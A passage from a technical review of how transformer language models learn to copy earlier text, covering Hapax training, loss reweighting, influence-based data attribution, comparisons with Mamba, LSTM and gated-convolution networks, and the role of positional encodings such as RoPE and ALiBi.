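In the normal model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, and their scores rose suddenly. In the Hapax model, only one head did, and its score rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. Repeating both kinds of training with two other random seeds gave 8 and 9 such heads in the normal models, and 1 and 2 in the Hapax models. Hapax also greatly weakened copying in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

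Some copying survived. At step 5,000 the Hapax model was about a seventh as accurate as the normal model, and by the end about a third, so copying seems to have improved even though training never rewarded an exact copy. One likely reason is that training still rewarded near-copies, such as "National" with and without a space in front of it. Another is that a model could pass the test without matching anything. The 25th token is the only one in the sequence that has appeared just once, so a model could find it by favouring tokens that have not yet recurred. A test that asked for the 13th token of the second copy would leave 13 such tokens to choose from. Some of the matching may also come from the random starting parameters, a possibility that Şahin and colleagues tested separately on an untrained model.

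### Does Hapax punish copying?

Hapax penalizes incorrect copying without rewarding correct copying, because it leaves only the correct cases out of the loss. In the ten-token example, the model can copy after the second A, the second B and the second E. Copying would be right after A and E, but Hapax leaves both answers out of the loss. After B, copying would predict C when the right answer is E, and that mistake counts toward the loss.

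The same holds for any input. If the current token has occurred before, whatever followed it then is never the right answer at a position that counts. The best strategy is therefore to look up the earlier continuations and give them a probability of zero. If they would otherwise have had a combined probability of q, ruling them out saves

ln(1/(1 − q)) per token,

which is 0.22 when q is 0.2. Confident copying, on the other hand, is expensive. A model that gives the copied token a probability of 0.9 has only 0.1 left for all the others. If it would have given that token 0.01 without a lookup, copying adds about 2.3 to its loss.

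Avoiding the earlier continuations takes the same search as copying them. A network that learned to avoid them could still have heads that attend to the token after the earlier match, but those heads would make that token less likely. Şahin and colleagues found that six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the Hapax model made the copied token less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model. Ordinary training therefore also produces some of these heads, but if Hapax had only removed the reward for copying, it is hard to see why there would be so many more of them.

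The Hapax model also seems to have become worse at predicting repeated English. When Şahin and colleagues gave it a Wikipedia passage twice, its accuracy on the last token of the second copy rose to about the level it could reach from a single reading, then fell as training continued. A model that had never learned to copy should have kept the accuracy that comes from knowing English.

The most telling result comes from a task in which the model reads five texts labelled with their sentiment and has to label a sixth. These are the scores of the models with 2.8 billion parameters:

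| Model | Examples chosen freely | No example has the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 61.9% | 20.6% |
| Hapax | 28.8% | 86.7% |

Şahin and colleagues infer that normal models get part of their accuracy on such tasks by copying labels from the examples. They interpret the Hapax models' high scores as a sign that models can still produce new answers without copying. A simpler explanation for this task is that the Hapax models avoid repeating labels. The same marker comes before every label, so a repeated label completes a marker-label pair that has already appeared, and Hapax training never counts such a token. If the only labels are positive and negative, and none of the five examples has the right label, then all five have the wrong one. A model that avoided repeating labels would then answer correctly without understanding the text. When both labels appear among the examples, the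 same habit would count against both, which fits the score of 28.8%.

Hapax therefore shows that training can suppress most copying in a transformer, even when the architecture and the repeats in the input stay the same. A transformer of this kind does not inevitably end up copying well. The result does not show that a model would fail to learn copying if copying were neither rewarded nor penalized, because a penalty could have erased a copying lookup or kept it from forming.

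### Turning the reward up as well as down

Omitting copyable tokens is the extreme case of giving them a different weight in the loss. Suppose that copying is right with probability r, and that each token a copy would predict correctly counts w times as much as other tokens. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the copied token a probability of

w r / (w r + 1 − r)

If copying is right 30% of the time, the weights have these effects:

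| Weight w | Best probability for the copied token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 4 | 63% |

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried these four weights on small text models with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward blocks. They trained four models at each weight, with different random seeds. To save time, they used only enough text for about 4,000 steps and repeated it to train for up to about 20,000 steps.

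To choose the tokens, they estimated how each of a trained model's 16 heads would respond if a given training token counted slightly more, rather than applying an exact rule about repeats. One pattern in these responses picked out tokens that continue a repeated pair. It was strongest for rare technical terms, such as the name of an enzyme in a biology abstract, from their second appearance onwards. Tokens that fitted the pattern well received the new weight, tokens that did not fit kept a weight of 1, and the rest received a weight in between.

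At weight 0, almost no induction heads formed. At weights 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores than at the normal weight. Models trained at the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those at weight 4 often had three.

Weight 0 has the same flaw as Hapax, since the tokens that keep their full weight include many on which copying fails. With only the result at weight 0, one could argue that the heads disappeared because copying was penalized on those tokens, and that the reward had never mattered. Weights 2 and 4 don't have this flaw because they increase the reward for copying, and the heads responded as the training-data explanation predicts.

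Previous-token heads were also weaker at weight 0. This may count against the idea that retrieval is a by-product of ordinary grammar. If grammar alone required strong previous-token heads, they should have formed whether or not training rewarded copying. In these models, the heads seem to have depended partly on the tokens that Wang and Murfet removed. However, removing those tokens also changed how the heads responded to word parts, word endings and numbers, so the models lost some training signal that had little to do with copying. Larger models also have more uses for the previous token, such as putting together words that the tokenizer has split.

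### Attacking the mechanism and leaving the data alone

Before they settled on Hapax, Şahin and colleagues tried to prevent copying by interfering with induction heads while every token still counted. They first added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (average prefix-matching score of all heads)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one version they measured the score on random repeated sequences, which they fed to the model alongside its normal training text. The model learned to avoid the attention pattern on those sequences but still showed it, and still copied, in natural text.

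In a second version, they measured the score on the training text. This did lower the score on both kinds of sequence, but the model still learned to copy random tokens at both reported penalty strengths. Its heads attended one token later than an induction head would. If the earlier passage reads A B C and the current token is A, an induction head attends to B, but these heads attended to C. They can still copy B from there because a previous-token head stores information about B at C's position.

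In models with 160 million parameters, Şahin and colleagues also tried to destroy induction heads by resetting a head to random values whenever its prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. New induction heads kept forming, and the models ended up with about three times as many heads scoring above 0.25 as a normal model. When the researchers also reset the optimiser's stored information about those heads, training stalled and every head's score rose.

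In these preliminary trials, the loss still rewarded copying, and the models either developed another way to copy or rebuilt what they had lost. In Hapax, the loss no longer rewarded copying, and most of the copying disappeared even though nobody had altered the heads. This is what one would expect if models learn to copy because the loss rewards it, and induction heads are only the most convenient way to do it.

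The trials also show that a low prefix-matching score does not prove that a model can't copy. Wang and Murfet measured heads and not copying accuracy, so their experiment doesn't establish how well their models could copy. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied how well language models predict human reading times. They found that regularisation, a constraint applied during training, can suppress the specialised attention heads that normally emerge early on. They count induction heads among these. A model treated this way might still retrieve by another route, like the penalised models of Şahin and colleagues.

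### Deleting the most influential samples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which pieces of training text an induction head comes from. They used influence functions, which estimate how a quantity f would change if one training sample z counted slightly more:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the loss on the sample, ∇ is the derivatives with respect to the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Chen and colleagues approximated H. Their f measured how strongly one chosen head promotes the right token in repeated random sequences, so a sample with a high positive influence should strengthen that head's copying. To keep the calculation manageable, they included only the chosen head's parameters.

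They retrained four Pythia models, with between 14 million and 160 million parameters, and scored the influence of every training sample from the period when induction heads form. For the smallest model, this was about a million samples between steps 1,000 and 1,999. The most influential samples were full of repetition and included XML files, program code, LaTeX, database records and apparently meaningless strings such as "Aczg" written over and over. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.

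Chen and colleagues then retrained the models with altered data. When they ignored the most influential samples, up to 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. When they duplicated such samples, the heads formed sooner. Ignoring or duplicating the same number of random samples made almost no difference. They made these changes only around the period when the heads formed, and the heads eventually reached similar scores in both cases.

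The scores came from a single head, so Chen and colleagues checked whether other heads changed too. In the model with 14 million parameters, samples chosen for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the others. In the model with 160 million, some heads grew stronger while others weakened, and one lost 0.26 of its score. A change in one head can therefore overstate the change in the whole model. They also disabled the chosen head in the smallest model during a copying task. The head's contribution to the right answer rose and fell with its prefix-matching score, so the score was a reasonable guide to how much that head copied in that model.

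### Is it only the number of repeats?

Chen and colleagues tested whether the influence functions were only measuring how many repeated pairs of tokens a sample had. As a control, they duplicated other samples that had the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the influential ones and were similar in subject area and in entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. The influential samples still had the largest effect.

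Repetition is therefore only part of what makes a sample effective. One possible reason is that copying lowers the loss more when the repeated tokens are otherwise hard to predict. A long encoded string in an XML file is nearly impossible to guess the first time and certain the second time, so copying it lowers the loss a lot. A repeated stock phrase may contain just as many repeated pairs, but copying it may help very little because the model could have predicted it anyway. Matching the samples' overall entropy would remove some of this difference but not necessarily all of it, because the repeated tokens could still differ in how predictable they are.

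Chen and colleagues also tested whether the structure of these samples matters more than their meaning. They used a language model to extract about 900 patterns from the influential samples and to write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction-head scores of all four models by between 10% and 16% by the end of the training period they studied, even though the patterns came from the smallest model's data. This fits the training-data explanation, which holds that a general lookup forms because many different things repeat, whatever their meaning.

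### Training on 5% of the samples

In another run, Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the samples during the period when induction heads form. The induction-head score still rose substantially.

This is compatible with Hapax, where leaving out less than a third of the tokens removed most copying, because the remaining 5% of samples is still a lot of text. Each training step normally used 1,024 samples, so about 51 were left. At 2,048 tokens per sample, that is roughly 104,000 tokens, and if a third of them complete an earlier pair, about 35,000 tokens in each step still rewarded copying. With fewer samples, the estimate of what the model should change is noisier, but on average it still points towards copying.

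Chen and colleagues describe induction heads as forming through steady accumulation. Influential samples were spread evenly through the period they studied, with no surge just before the heads appeared. Replacing the influential samples in one stretch of training with ones from earlier or later stretches also worked, so no particular batch of text seems to trigger the heads.

The timing of repeated patterns still matters. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, gave these patterns extra weight at different times in training. The extra weight sped up the development of induction heads much more when the circuit was beginning to form than when they applied it earlier. This can occur even if the supply of useful samples is even, because a sample's effect also depends on what the model has already learned. In the simplified model of Zucchet and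 colleagues, for example, attention can hardly improve until the output layer has begun to use what attention retrieves.

### Why deletion delays copying and Hapax suppresses it

The effect of changing the training data depends on what the remaining data reward. When Chen and colleagues removed the most influential samples, this only delayed the induction heads. In the experiments of Şahin and colleagues and of Wang and Murfet, most of the copying or nearly all of the induction heads disappeared.

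| Intervention | Does copying pay on what remains? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equally many tokens left out at random (Şahin and colleagues) | As much as before | Almost normal copying |
| Random 95% of samples ignored (Chen and colleagues) | As much as before, with more noise | Heads still develop |
| Up to 10% of samples deleted, chosen by influence (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, but less | Heads delayed, similar final scores |
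| Copyable tokens given weight 0 (Wang and Murfet) | Little or not at all | Almost no induction heads |
| Hapax (Şahin and colleagues) | No, exact copying is always wrong | Most copying lost |

Deleting whole samples removes the reward for copying only if nearly all of them are deleted, because repeats occur throughout ordinary text. Even if the deleted 10% had provided half of the total influence, the other 90% would still have pushed the model towards copying, only more slowly. Hapax and the weight of 0 work inside each sample. They stop rewarding correct copying wherever it occurs but still penalize incorrect copying, so more training on the same data doesn't restore the reward.

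The results also fit the threshold Aoyama and colleagues found, where reliability mattered more than frequency. Leaving out tokens or samples at random makes opportunities to copy rarer in the loss, but copying still succeeds in the same proportion of them, whereas Hapax reduces that proportion to zero.

No intervention in the table makes copying exactly neutral. Copying would bring neither a gain nor a loss if the weighted chance that it is right equalled q, the probability that the model would give the copied token without a lookup. Setting w r / (w r + 1 − r) equal to q gives

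w = q(1 − r) / (r(1 − q))

With r at 0.3 and q at 0.05, the neutral weight is about 0.12, between the weights of 0 and 1 that Wang and Murfet tried. No single weight would be neutral for every token, because r and q differ between a rare surname and a phrase like "of the".

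## Does retrieval change when the architecture changes and the data stay the same?

Hapax kept the architecture the same and changed what training rewarded. The reverse experiment trains different architectures on the same data. A network that copies worse than a transformer may lack the memory to hold the first copy, need more training to learn the lookup, or end up less accurate however long it trains. Theory can show how much memory copying takes, but measuring learning speed and final accuracy requires training runs.

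### How much a fixed memory can hold

Suppose that a recurrent network, such as an LSTM or the state-space model Mamba, has a fixed-size summary of b bits and must write out a string of n tokens it has just read, drawn from a vocabulary of V. What it writes depends only on the summary. The summary has 2ᵇ possible values, so the network can write at most 2ᵇ different strings, but there are Vⁿ strings it might have to copy. For random strings, Jelassi and colleagues derive the limit

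share of strings copied correctly ≤ 2ᵇ / Vⁿ

The network therefore can't copy every string of n tokens once n log₂ V exceeds b, where V is the vocabulary size and b is the number of bits in the summary. For example, a summary of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so the limit is about 2,050 tokens. Beyond that, each additional token reduces the maximum fraction of strings the network can copy correctly by a factor of 50,000. An amino acid carries only 4.3 bits, so the same summary could hold about 7,400 amino acids.

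Attention avoids this limit because its memory grows with the input. For example, Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers and a width of 1,024. It stores a key and a value for each token in every layer, or 2 × 12 × 1,024 = 24,576 numbers per token.

The bound limits what a network with a fixed memory can learn. It doesn't show that a transformer, or any network with enough memory, will learn to copy.

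A fixed memory is a handicap only when the network has to store the input before receiving any indication of which part matters. In *Indexing*, Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) studied a simple lookup in which the network receives n bits and a number i and must output the i-th bit. They proved how many layers a network needs for this task if its number of parameters grows more slowly than any power of n.

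| Next-token network | Layers needed if i comes before the bits | Layers needed if i comes after the bits |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with ordinary attention | 2 | 1 |
| Transformer with linear attention | 2 | No fixed number is enough |
| State-space model | 2 | No fixed number is enough |
| Recurrent network with a nonlinear update | 1 | No fixed number is enough |

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so a fixed-size running sum can replace the stored keys and values. These results hold even if the network computes with unlimited precision. The proof bounds how much a network can read out of a few numbers in a few operations. Counting bits would not work, because with unlimited precision a single number could contain the whole input.

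A next-token model reads a repeat in the harder order, because the second copy, which indicates where to look, comes after the first. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also trained networks on inputs of 64 bits. When the number indicating which bit to retrieve came after the bits, recurrent, Mamba and next-token linear-attention networks of up to four layers failed in every run. Sixty-four bits would fit into two 32-bit numbers, so the difficulty seems to have been storing them in a form the network could read, or finding that form through training.

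Jelassi and colleagues found the same effect of order in a task closer to copying. The network received a random string and a short stretch taken from it, and had to write what followed that stretch. They trained the networks on strings of up to 30 tokens and tested them on longer ones. When the stretch came after the string, the transformers lost little accuracy at up to 100 tokens, but Mamba and an LSTM did poorly on strings longer than 30 tokens. When the stretch came first, Mamba and the LSTM were perfect on the longer strings and beat some of the transformers.

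### How fast different networks learn to copy

The clearest measurements of learning speed come from models trained only to copy. Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy random strings of letters. They also trained an LSTM with about 40 million parameters, the largest they could train successfully.

| Longest string in training | Examples Mamba needed, compared with the transformer | Examples the LSTM needed |
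|---|---|---|
| 30 letters | About 10 times as many | About 100 times as many |
| 300 letters | About 100 times as many | Did not learn in the time allowed |

Lack of memory can't explain these differences. A string of 300 letters carries 300 × 4.7 = 1,410 bits. Mamba keeps 32 numbers for each of at least 1,024 channels in each of its 24 layers, and the LSTM has four layers of 1,024 units, so both could store the string many times over. The models differed in how quickly they learned to use their memory. This is good evidence that transformers learn the lookup easily, at least when every example rewards it.

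With enough training, the networks can reach the same accuracy and still have learned different things. All of them eventually copied strings of up to 50 letters perfectly. But when Jelassi and colleagues tested them on longer strings, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost at once, while the transformers' accuracy declined more gradually, at a rate that depended on their positional encoding.

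One of these transformers seems to have learned to match about five tokens at a time. Jelassi and colleagues put two copies of the same sequence of tokens inside the string, usually followed by different tokens. Accuracy fell only when the repeated sequence was five tokens or longer, as one would expect if the network could no longer distinguish the two places.

### Different networks trained on the same text

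In ordinary text, copying competes with everything else a model can learn. Jelassi and colleagues compared public Pythia transformers with public Mamba models of similar size, from about 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families used the same tokenizer and the same training data, the Pile, but different teams trained them.

Jelassi and colleagues gave each model two copies of a passage, followed by the passage's first word, and tested whether it could write the third copy. The smallest transformer did far better than the largest Mamba model, even though the large Mamba models had enough memory to hold the passage and slightly lower perplexity on the Pile. When the researchers shuffled the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, the largest Mamba model failed on every passage of 300 tokens. The smallest transformer also beat the largest Mamba model at finding a number in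 a phone book with 70 or more entries.

An older comparison is less favorable to transformers. In *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) tested an LSTM and a 12-layer transformer, both trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They gave the models a short story in which a character writes down a list of nouns and later reads it again. They measured surprisal, which is the loss in bits, and divided its average on the list's second appearance by its average on the first. They also tested the public GPT-2, which has nearly the same architecture as their transformer but was trained on about 8 million web documents.

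| Model | Same list again | Same nouns in a new order | New nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer transformer, Wikitext-103 | 88% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-2 | 2% | 58% | 96% |

A noun with a surprisal of 10 bits has a probability of 1 in 1,024. A ratio of 88% raises that probability only to about 1 in 450, while a ratio of 2% raises it to 87%.

The LSTM did worse than either. With 26 tokens between the lists, its surprisal fell by about 5%, and only when the nouns belonged to one category, such as birds. Surprisal fell about as much when the nouns were repeated in a different order, so the LSTM seems to have retained the list's topic rather than the list itself. The LSTM had more parameters than the transformer (182 million against 108 million), but the two models split text into tokens differently, which complicates the comparison.

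On the same data, the transformer retrieved slightly better than the LSTM, but the difference between the two transformers was much larger. Evidently, a model with an architecture well suited to copying can still copy little after training on a small collection of text. Armeni and colleagues did not train an LSTM on the larger collection, so their results don't show how much it would have gained.

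### Where the difference appears in the loss

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) controlled the training more closely in *Zoology*. They trained 17 language models on the Pile with the same software, most of them on 10 billion tokens. Several were gated convolutions, which combine information over fixed distances and then multiply the result, entry by entry, by another function of the input.

To find the tokens that a model could predict by copying, Arora and colleagues took those that complete a pair already seen in the same input, but only if the pair had occurred at most 1,250 times in training. This leaves out stock phrases such as "of the", which is why only 6.4% of tokens qualify, far fewer than the 31.7% that Hapax removes. These are the perplexities of models with about 360 million parameters:

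| Network | All tokens | Rare pairs that repeat | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV (gated) | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena (gated) | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 (gated) | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
| Convolution without gating | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 |

RWKV is slightly better than the transformer on ordinary tokens and worse only on the repeated pairs. The convolution without gating, the closest of these to the protein model CARP, predicts repeated pairs no better than other tokens. Size doesn't make up for the difference. A transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on the repeated pairs, against 3.43 for a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

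*Zoology* attributes 82% of the average gap in loss to these pairs, which may be too high. For the Hyena model in the table, the paper reports 98%, but the pairs account for 0.064 × ln(3.83/1.98) = 0.042 of a total gap of ln(10.07/9.44) = 0.065, or about 65%. Even 65% is about ten times the pairs' share of the tokens, which is 6.4%.

As in the protein comparison, copying helped predict the training data in every case, so these results don't show what a transformer would do if it were trained on data where copying didn't help.

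### Networks that retrieve without attention

Networks without attention can learn to retrieve if they are large enough for the task. Arora and colleagues trained two-layer networks on lists of random token pairs, each followed by several tokens from the list in a different order. The network had to supply the partner of each of these later tokens. Transformers with a width of 64 solved the task at every length tried, up to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the number of tokens in the input.

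Earlier tests had not revealed this difference. Each input required only one lookup, always at the same place, and the tests used fewer than 50 kinds of token. Gated convolutions passed them perfectly, but real text requires many lookups at varying distances. When Arora and colleagues let the convolution's filters depend on where matching tokens stood, the width it needed hardly grew with input length. The usual gated convolution therefore probably struggles because, like CARP, it has to learn each distance separately.

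State-space models trained on text also develop a lookup mechanism that works much like a transformer's. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) gave models a list of entries such as "scallops:84" and asked for the number paired with one word. In the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, a "gather" head collects the contents of each entry at the line break that ends it. An "aggregate" head in a later layer then attends from the question to the line break of the right entry. The pair resembles a previous-token head and an induction head, except that the first head summarises a whole entry instead of a single token.

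Bick and colleagues looked for the same two steps in two state-space models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. To answer with a letter, a model has to look up which letter stands beside the answer it favours. In each model they removed most of the late layers and found the few heads on which the remaining network depended. (A state-space layer also has heads, meaning parts that combine information across positions separately.)

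| Model | Aggregate heads kept | Share of its MMLU score recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 1 | 98% |
| Llamba-8B (state-space) | 2 | 95% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B (state-space) | 4 | 86% |

The state-space heads spread their weight over neighbouring tokens instead of concentrating it on the right one, which probably explains why these models need more of these heads. But the models were trained on different data, and Llamba was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, so it could have inherited that transformer's two-step solution. Falcon-Mamba was not trained to imitate that transformer, so it is better evidence that training can produce a similar lookup in a network without attention.

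### What a few attention heads add

Networks that combine attention with other layers allow a closer comparison, because both kinds of layer train together on the same data. Bick and colleagues studied Zamba2-7B, which has mostly Mamba layers and a few attention layers. They blocked the aggregate step in nine of its attention heads and left the Mamba layers unchanged. The model's MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9% (guessing gives 25%), while its scores on general knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. Either kind of layer could have learned the lookup during training, but the model came to depend on attention for it.

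Arora and colleagues had already added just three attention layers to a simple gated convolution with about 350 million parameters. Its perplexity on repeated pairs fell from 5.98 to 1.95, about the same as the transformer's. Its overall perplexity fell from 11.01 to 8.59, below the transformer's 9.44.

To check that the improvement came from retrieval, they then limited where the added layers could act. With attention only at tokens that had already occurred in the input, overall perplexity was 9.54, nearly as good as the transformer's. With attention at randomly chosen tokens, it was 12.94, worse than with no attention. The benefit therefore depends on applying attention where a lookup can help.

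Later work found that very few attention heads are needed for retrieval. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, disabled each of the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B in turn and ranked them by how much accuracy the model lost on a list-lookup test. They kept the top heads, replaced the others with state-space heads and trained the new network to imitate the original.

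| Attention heads kept | Accuracy on the list-lookup test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% |
| 5 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% |
| All 512 | 99.4% |

Scores on general-knowledge tests barely changed, even with no attention heads. With the retrieval heads in place, the model also lost little accuracy when its state-space heads had only an eighth of their memory. Bick and colleagues infer that state-space models use much of their large memory to compensate for poor retrieval.

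This experiment shows that a network can carry out a lookup with only ten attention heads, but it is weaker evidence that a network could learn to do so with only ten. The heads came from a transformer that had already learned to retrieve, and they started with their trained parameters. A network trained from scratch with ten attention heads in random places might do much worse.

### Changing the depth and the keys

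Comparisons between transformers are better controlled than comparisons with other kinds of network, because most of the design stays the same. Depth is the simplest part of the design to change. In models with at least two layers, Olsson and colleagues found that the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of an input grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. Neither change occurred in the one-layer model.

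Models of different depth also differ in size and in what else they can compute. Olsson and colleagues therefore designed a smaller change, which they call smeared keys. In an ordinary layer, the key at each position depends only on that position's own vector. With smeared keys, each head mixes in the key of the token before:

new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

The network learns s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head.

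In the same string, K R D W A M Q E T H K, suppose the query of the last K has a match score of 10 with the ordinary key of K and 0 with every other key. The new key at R contains a share 1 − s of K's key, so R gets a score of 10(1 − s), while the first K gets 10s. With s = 0.1, the scores are 9 and 1, and the head attends almost entirely to R, the token it should copy. With s = 0.5, both scores are 5, and the head attends equally to R and the first K. A single layer can therefore do what otherwise takes two if it learns a small s.

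Olsson and colleagues made a small change to the architecture, smeared keys, which adds one parameter per head. With this change, one-layer models showed the abrupt improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack, and models with two or more layers showed it earlier than usual. But Olsson and colleagues measured the effect through the loss on ordinary text, so their result doesn't establish how accurately the one-layer models would copy a random string.

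Smearing is a convolution over two neighbouring keys. Mamba also has short convolutions, which mix each token with the few before it. Such convolutions can perform the first step of the lookup by recording what came before each token, but the network still has to find the right record later. The protein model LC-PLM uses Mamba layers but failed to exploit even very short repeats, so building in the first step is evidently not enough.

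Having two or more layers also does not ensure that a transformer will learn to copy in order. Armeni and colleagues trained transformers with 1, 3, 6 and 12 layers on Wikitext-103. When a list of nouns appeared a second time, the three-layer model's surprisal fell to 85% of its first value, whether or not the nouns were in the same order. Only the models with 6 and 12 layers were sensitive to order. Three layers are enough for an induction head, so the three-layer model probably lacked sufficient training or capacity for everything else it had to learn.

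### Adding a component for copying

If attention were all that a transformer needed for copying, a separate copying component should make little difference. *Copy-Paste Language Models*, published in October 2026, tests this with pairs of models that have the same training data and settings. One model in each pair has an extra component that points to an earlier position and copies the token there. The final prediction is a mixture,

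p(token) = (1 − λ) × p_usual(token) + λ × p_copy(token)

where the model chooses λ afresh for each prediction. For example, if λ is 0.9 and the component puts 95% of its weight on R, then R gets a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. No part of the training tells the model when to copy, since it learns λ from the ordinary loss.

With 1.7 billion parameters and full attention, the models with the component copied random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested. The ordinary transformer did worse when the copies were further apart. For a sequence of 1,024 random tokens and its copy, its loss on the copy was 13.8, higher than the 10.8 expected from blind guessing, even though the whole input was only half as long as the training inputs. The models with the component also learned faster, reaching the ordinary transformer's final loss in about four fifths of the training.

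The component presumably takes over part of the work of induction heads, which would explain why these models form far fewer of them.

The paper traces most of the benefit to the transformer's output layer. This layer turns a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers into scores for tens of thousands of tokens, and during training the corrections to those scores must pass back through the same narrow vector. In a model with 135 million parameters, more than 99% of the correction signal was lost. The copying component chooses among positions in the input instead of the whole vocabulary, so it loses much less of the signal, especially near the start of an input.

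Several experiments support this account. On sequences of one repeated symbol, an ordinary model with a vocabulary of 512,000 reached only 34% accuracy, while a model with the component solved the task. Blocking the component's corrections from reaching the rest of the network removed most of its benefit. The component also did not improve models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than the vector.

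A protein model predicts one of about twenty amino acids, so its output layer should not have this problem either. The small vocabulary may partly explain why protein transformers complete random repeats almost perfectly, in addition to any effect of attention or the training data.

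## What does positional encoding contribute?

Copying depends on position, which transformers with the same layers and training data can represent differently. Matching by content finds the earlier occurrence of a token, but the token to copy is the one after it, so the circuit needs a previous-token head. Without a positional encoding, a head in the first layer can't single out the previous token, because its output would be the same if the earlier tokens came in any other order. Encodings differ in how they make the one-place offset available.

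### Attending one place back

GPT-2 uses a learned absolute encoding. It learns a vector pᵢ for each position i and adds it to the token's own vector. If these position vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the query-key matrix

W_QK = c Σᵢ pᵢ pᵢ₋₁ᵀ

gives a score of c to the previous position and 0 to every other. But the matrix has a separate term for each position, so a model with inputs of 1,024 tokens has to learn "attend one place back" 1,023 times.

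Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences of 256 tokens. With absolute encoding, the first layer mostly failed to attend to the previous token beyond position 128, even though training covered those positions. With a relative encoding, which represents each token's distance from the current one, the network learned more than 90% of the associations it needed. These associations link the distance to particular tokens, so they work at any position but can fail for tokens that never occurred in training. Absolute encoding can handle such tokens but fail at some positions.

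Rotary encoding (RoPE) is a relative encoding that many recent text models use. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It turns a query's arrow by θ for every position up to i, and a key's arrow by θ for every position up to j. The product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so the positions affect the score only through their difference:

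score(i, j) = Σₘ cₘ cos( θₘ(i − j) − φₘ )

θₘ is the turn per position for pair m, cₘ is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and φₘ is the angle from the query's arrow to the key's before any turning. If the network learns φₘ = θₘ for every pair, each term becomes cₘ cos(θₘ(i − j − 1)), which is highest when the key is one place before the query. The same parameters work at every position.

A single pair of dimensions would not be enough to pick out the previous token, because its rotation repeats. With θ = 1 radian, a token 45 places back scores cos 44, or 0.9998, almost the same as the previous token's 1. A slower pair with θ = 0.1 separates them: the previous token still scores 1, but the distant token scores cos 4.4, or −0.31.

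Linear bias (ALiBi) leaves the vectors unchanged and subtracts a penalty for distance:

score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d − m(i − j)

Each head has its own fixed slope m. With a slope of 1/2 and equal content scores, the current token gets 39% of the attention, the previous one 24% and the one before that 14%. Position alone therefore never gives the previous token the most attention. But the network already has the current token and can subtract it, which leaves the previous token with the largest share of the remainder.

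The penalty also restricts long-distance copying to heads with shallow slopes. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, the penalty is 500 for a slope of 1/2 but only 3.9 for a slope of 1/256.

Jelassi and colleagues proved that two layers can copy using a variant called Hard-ALiBi, in which some heads attend only to the last few tokens and others attend to the whole context without a penalty. A head that attends equally to the last two tokens returns their average, and subtracting half of the current token leaves half of the previous one.

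### Models without any encoding

A next-token model can recover position without a positional encoding, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Wang and Sato use this to show that three layers are enough for an induction head. The input begins with a start marker, and one entry of each token's vector is 1 for that marker and 0 for every other token. If a head at position t attends equally to all t tokens up to that point, the average of this entry is 1/t. The feed-forward block can convert 1/t into the position t, and the other two layers can then act as a previous-token head and an induction head.

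This signal weakens in long inputs. Positions 4 and 5 give values of 0.25 and 0.20, but the values for positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only about one millionth.

A masked model such as ESM2 can't use this method, because every position sees the whole input. Without an encoding, shuffling the input would just shuffle the predictions the same way, so the model could not tell which residues are next to the hidden one. If a sequence is written out exactly twice, the model could in principle still identify the hidden letter by counting, since every other letter occurs an even number of times. But to look up a residue by its neighbours, masked models need some positional encoding, unlike next-token models.

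### Making the encoding stronger

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, varied the strength of the positional encoding and kept the data the same. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on Wikitext-103. They multiplied the learned position vectors by a factor between 0 and 2 before adding them to the token vectors.

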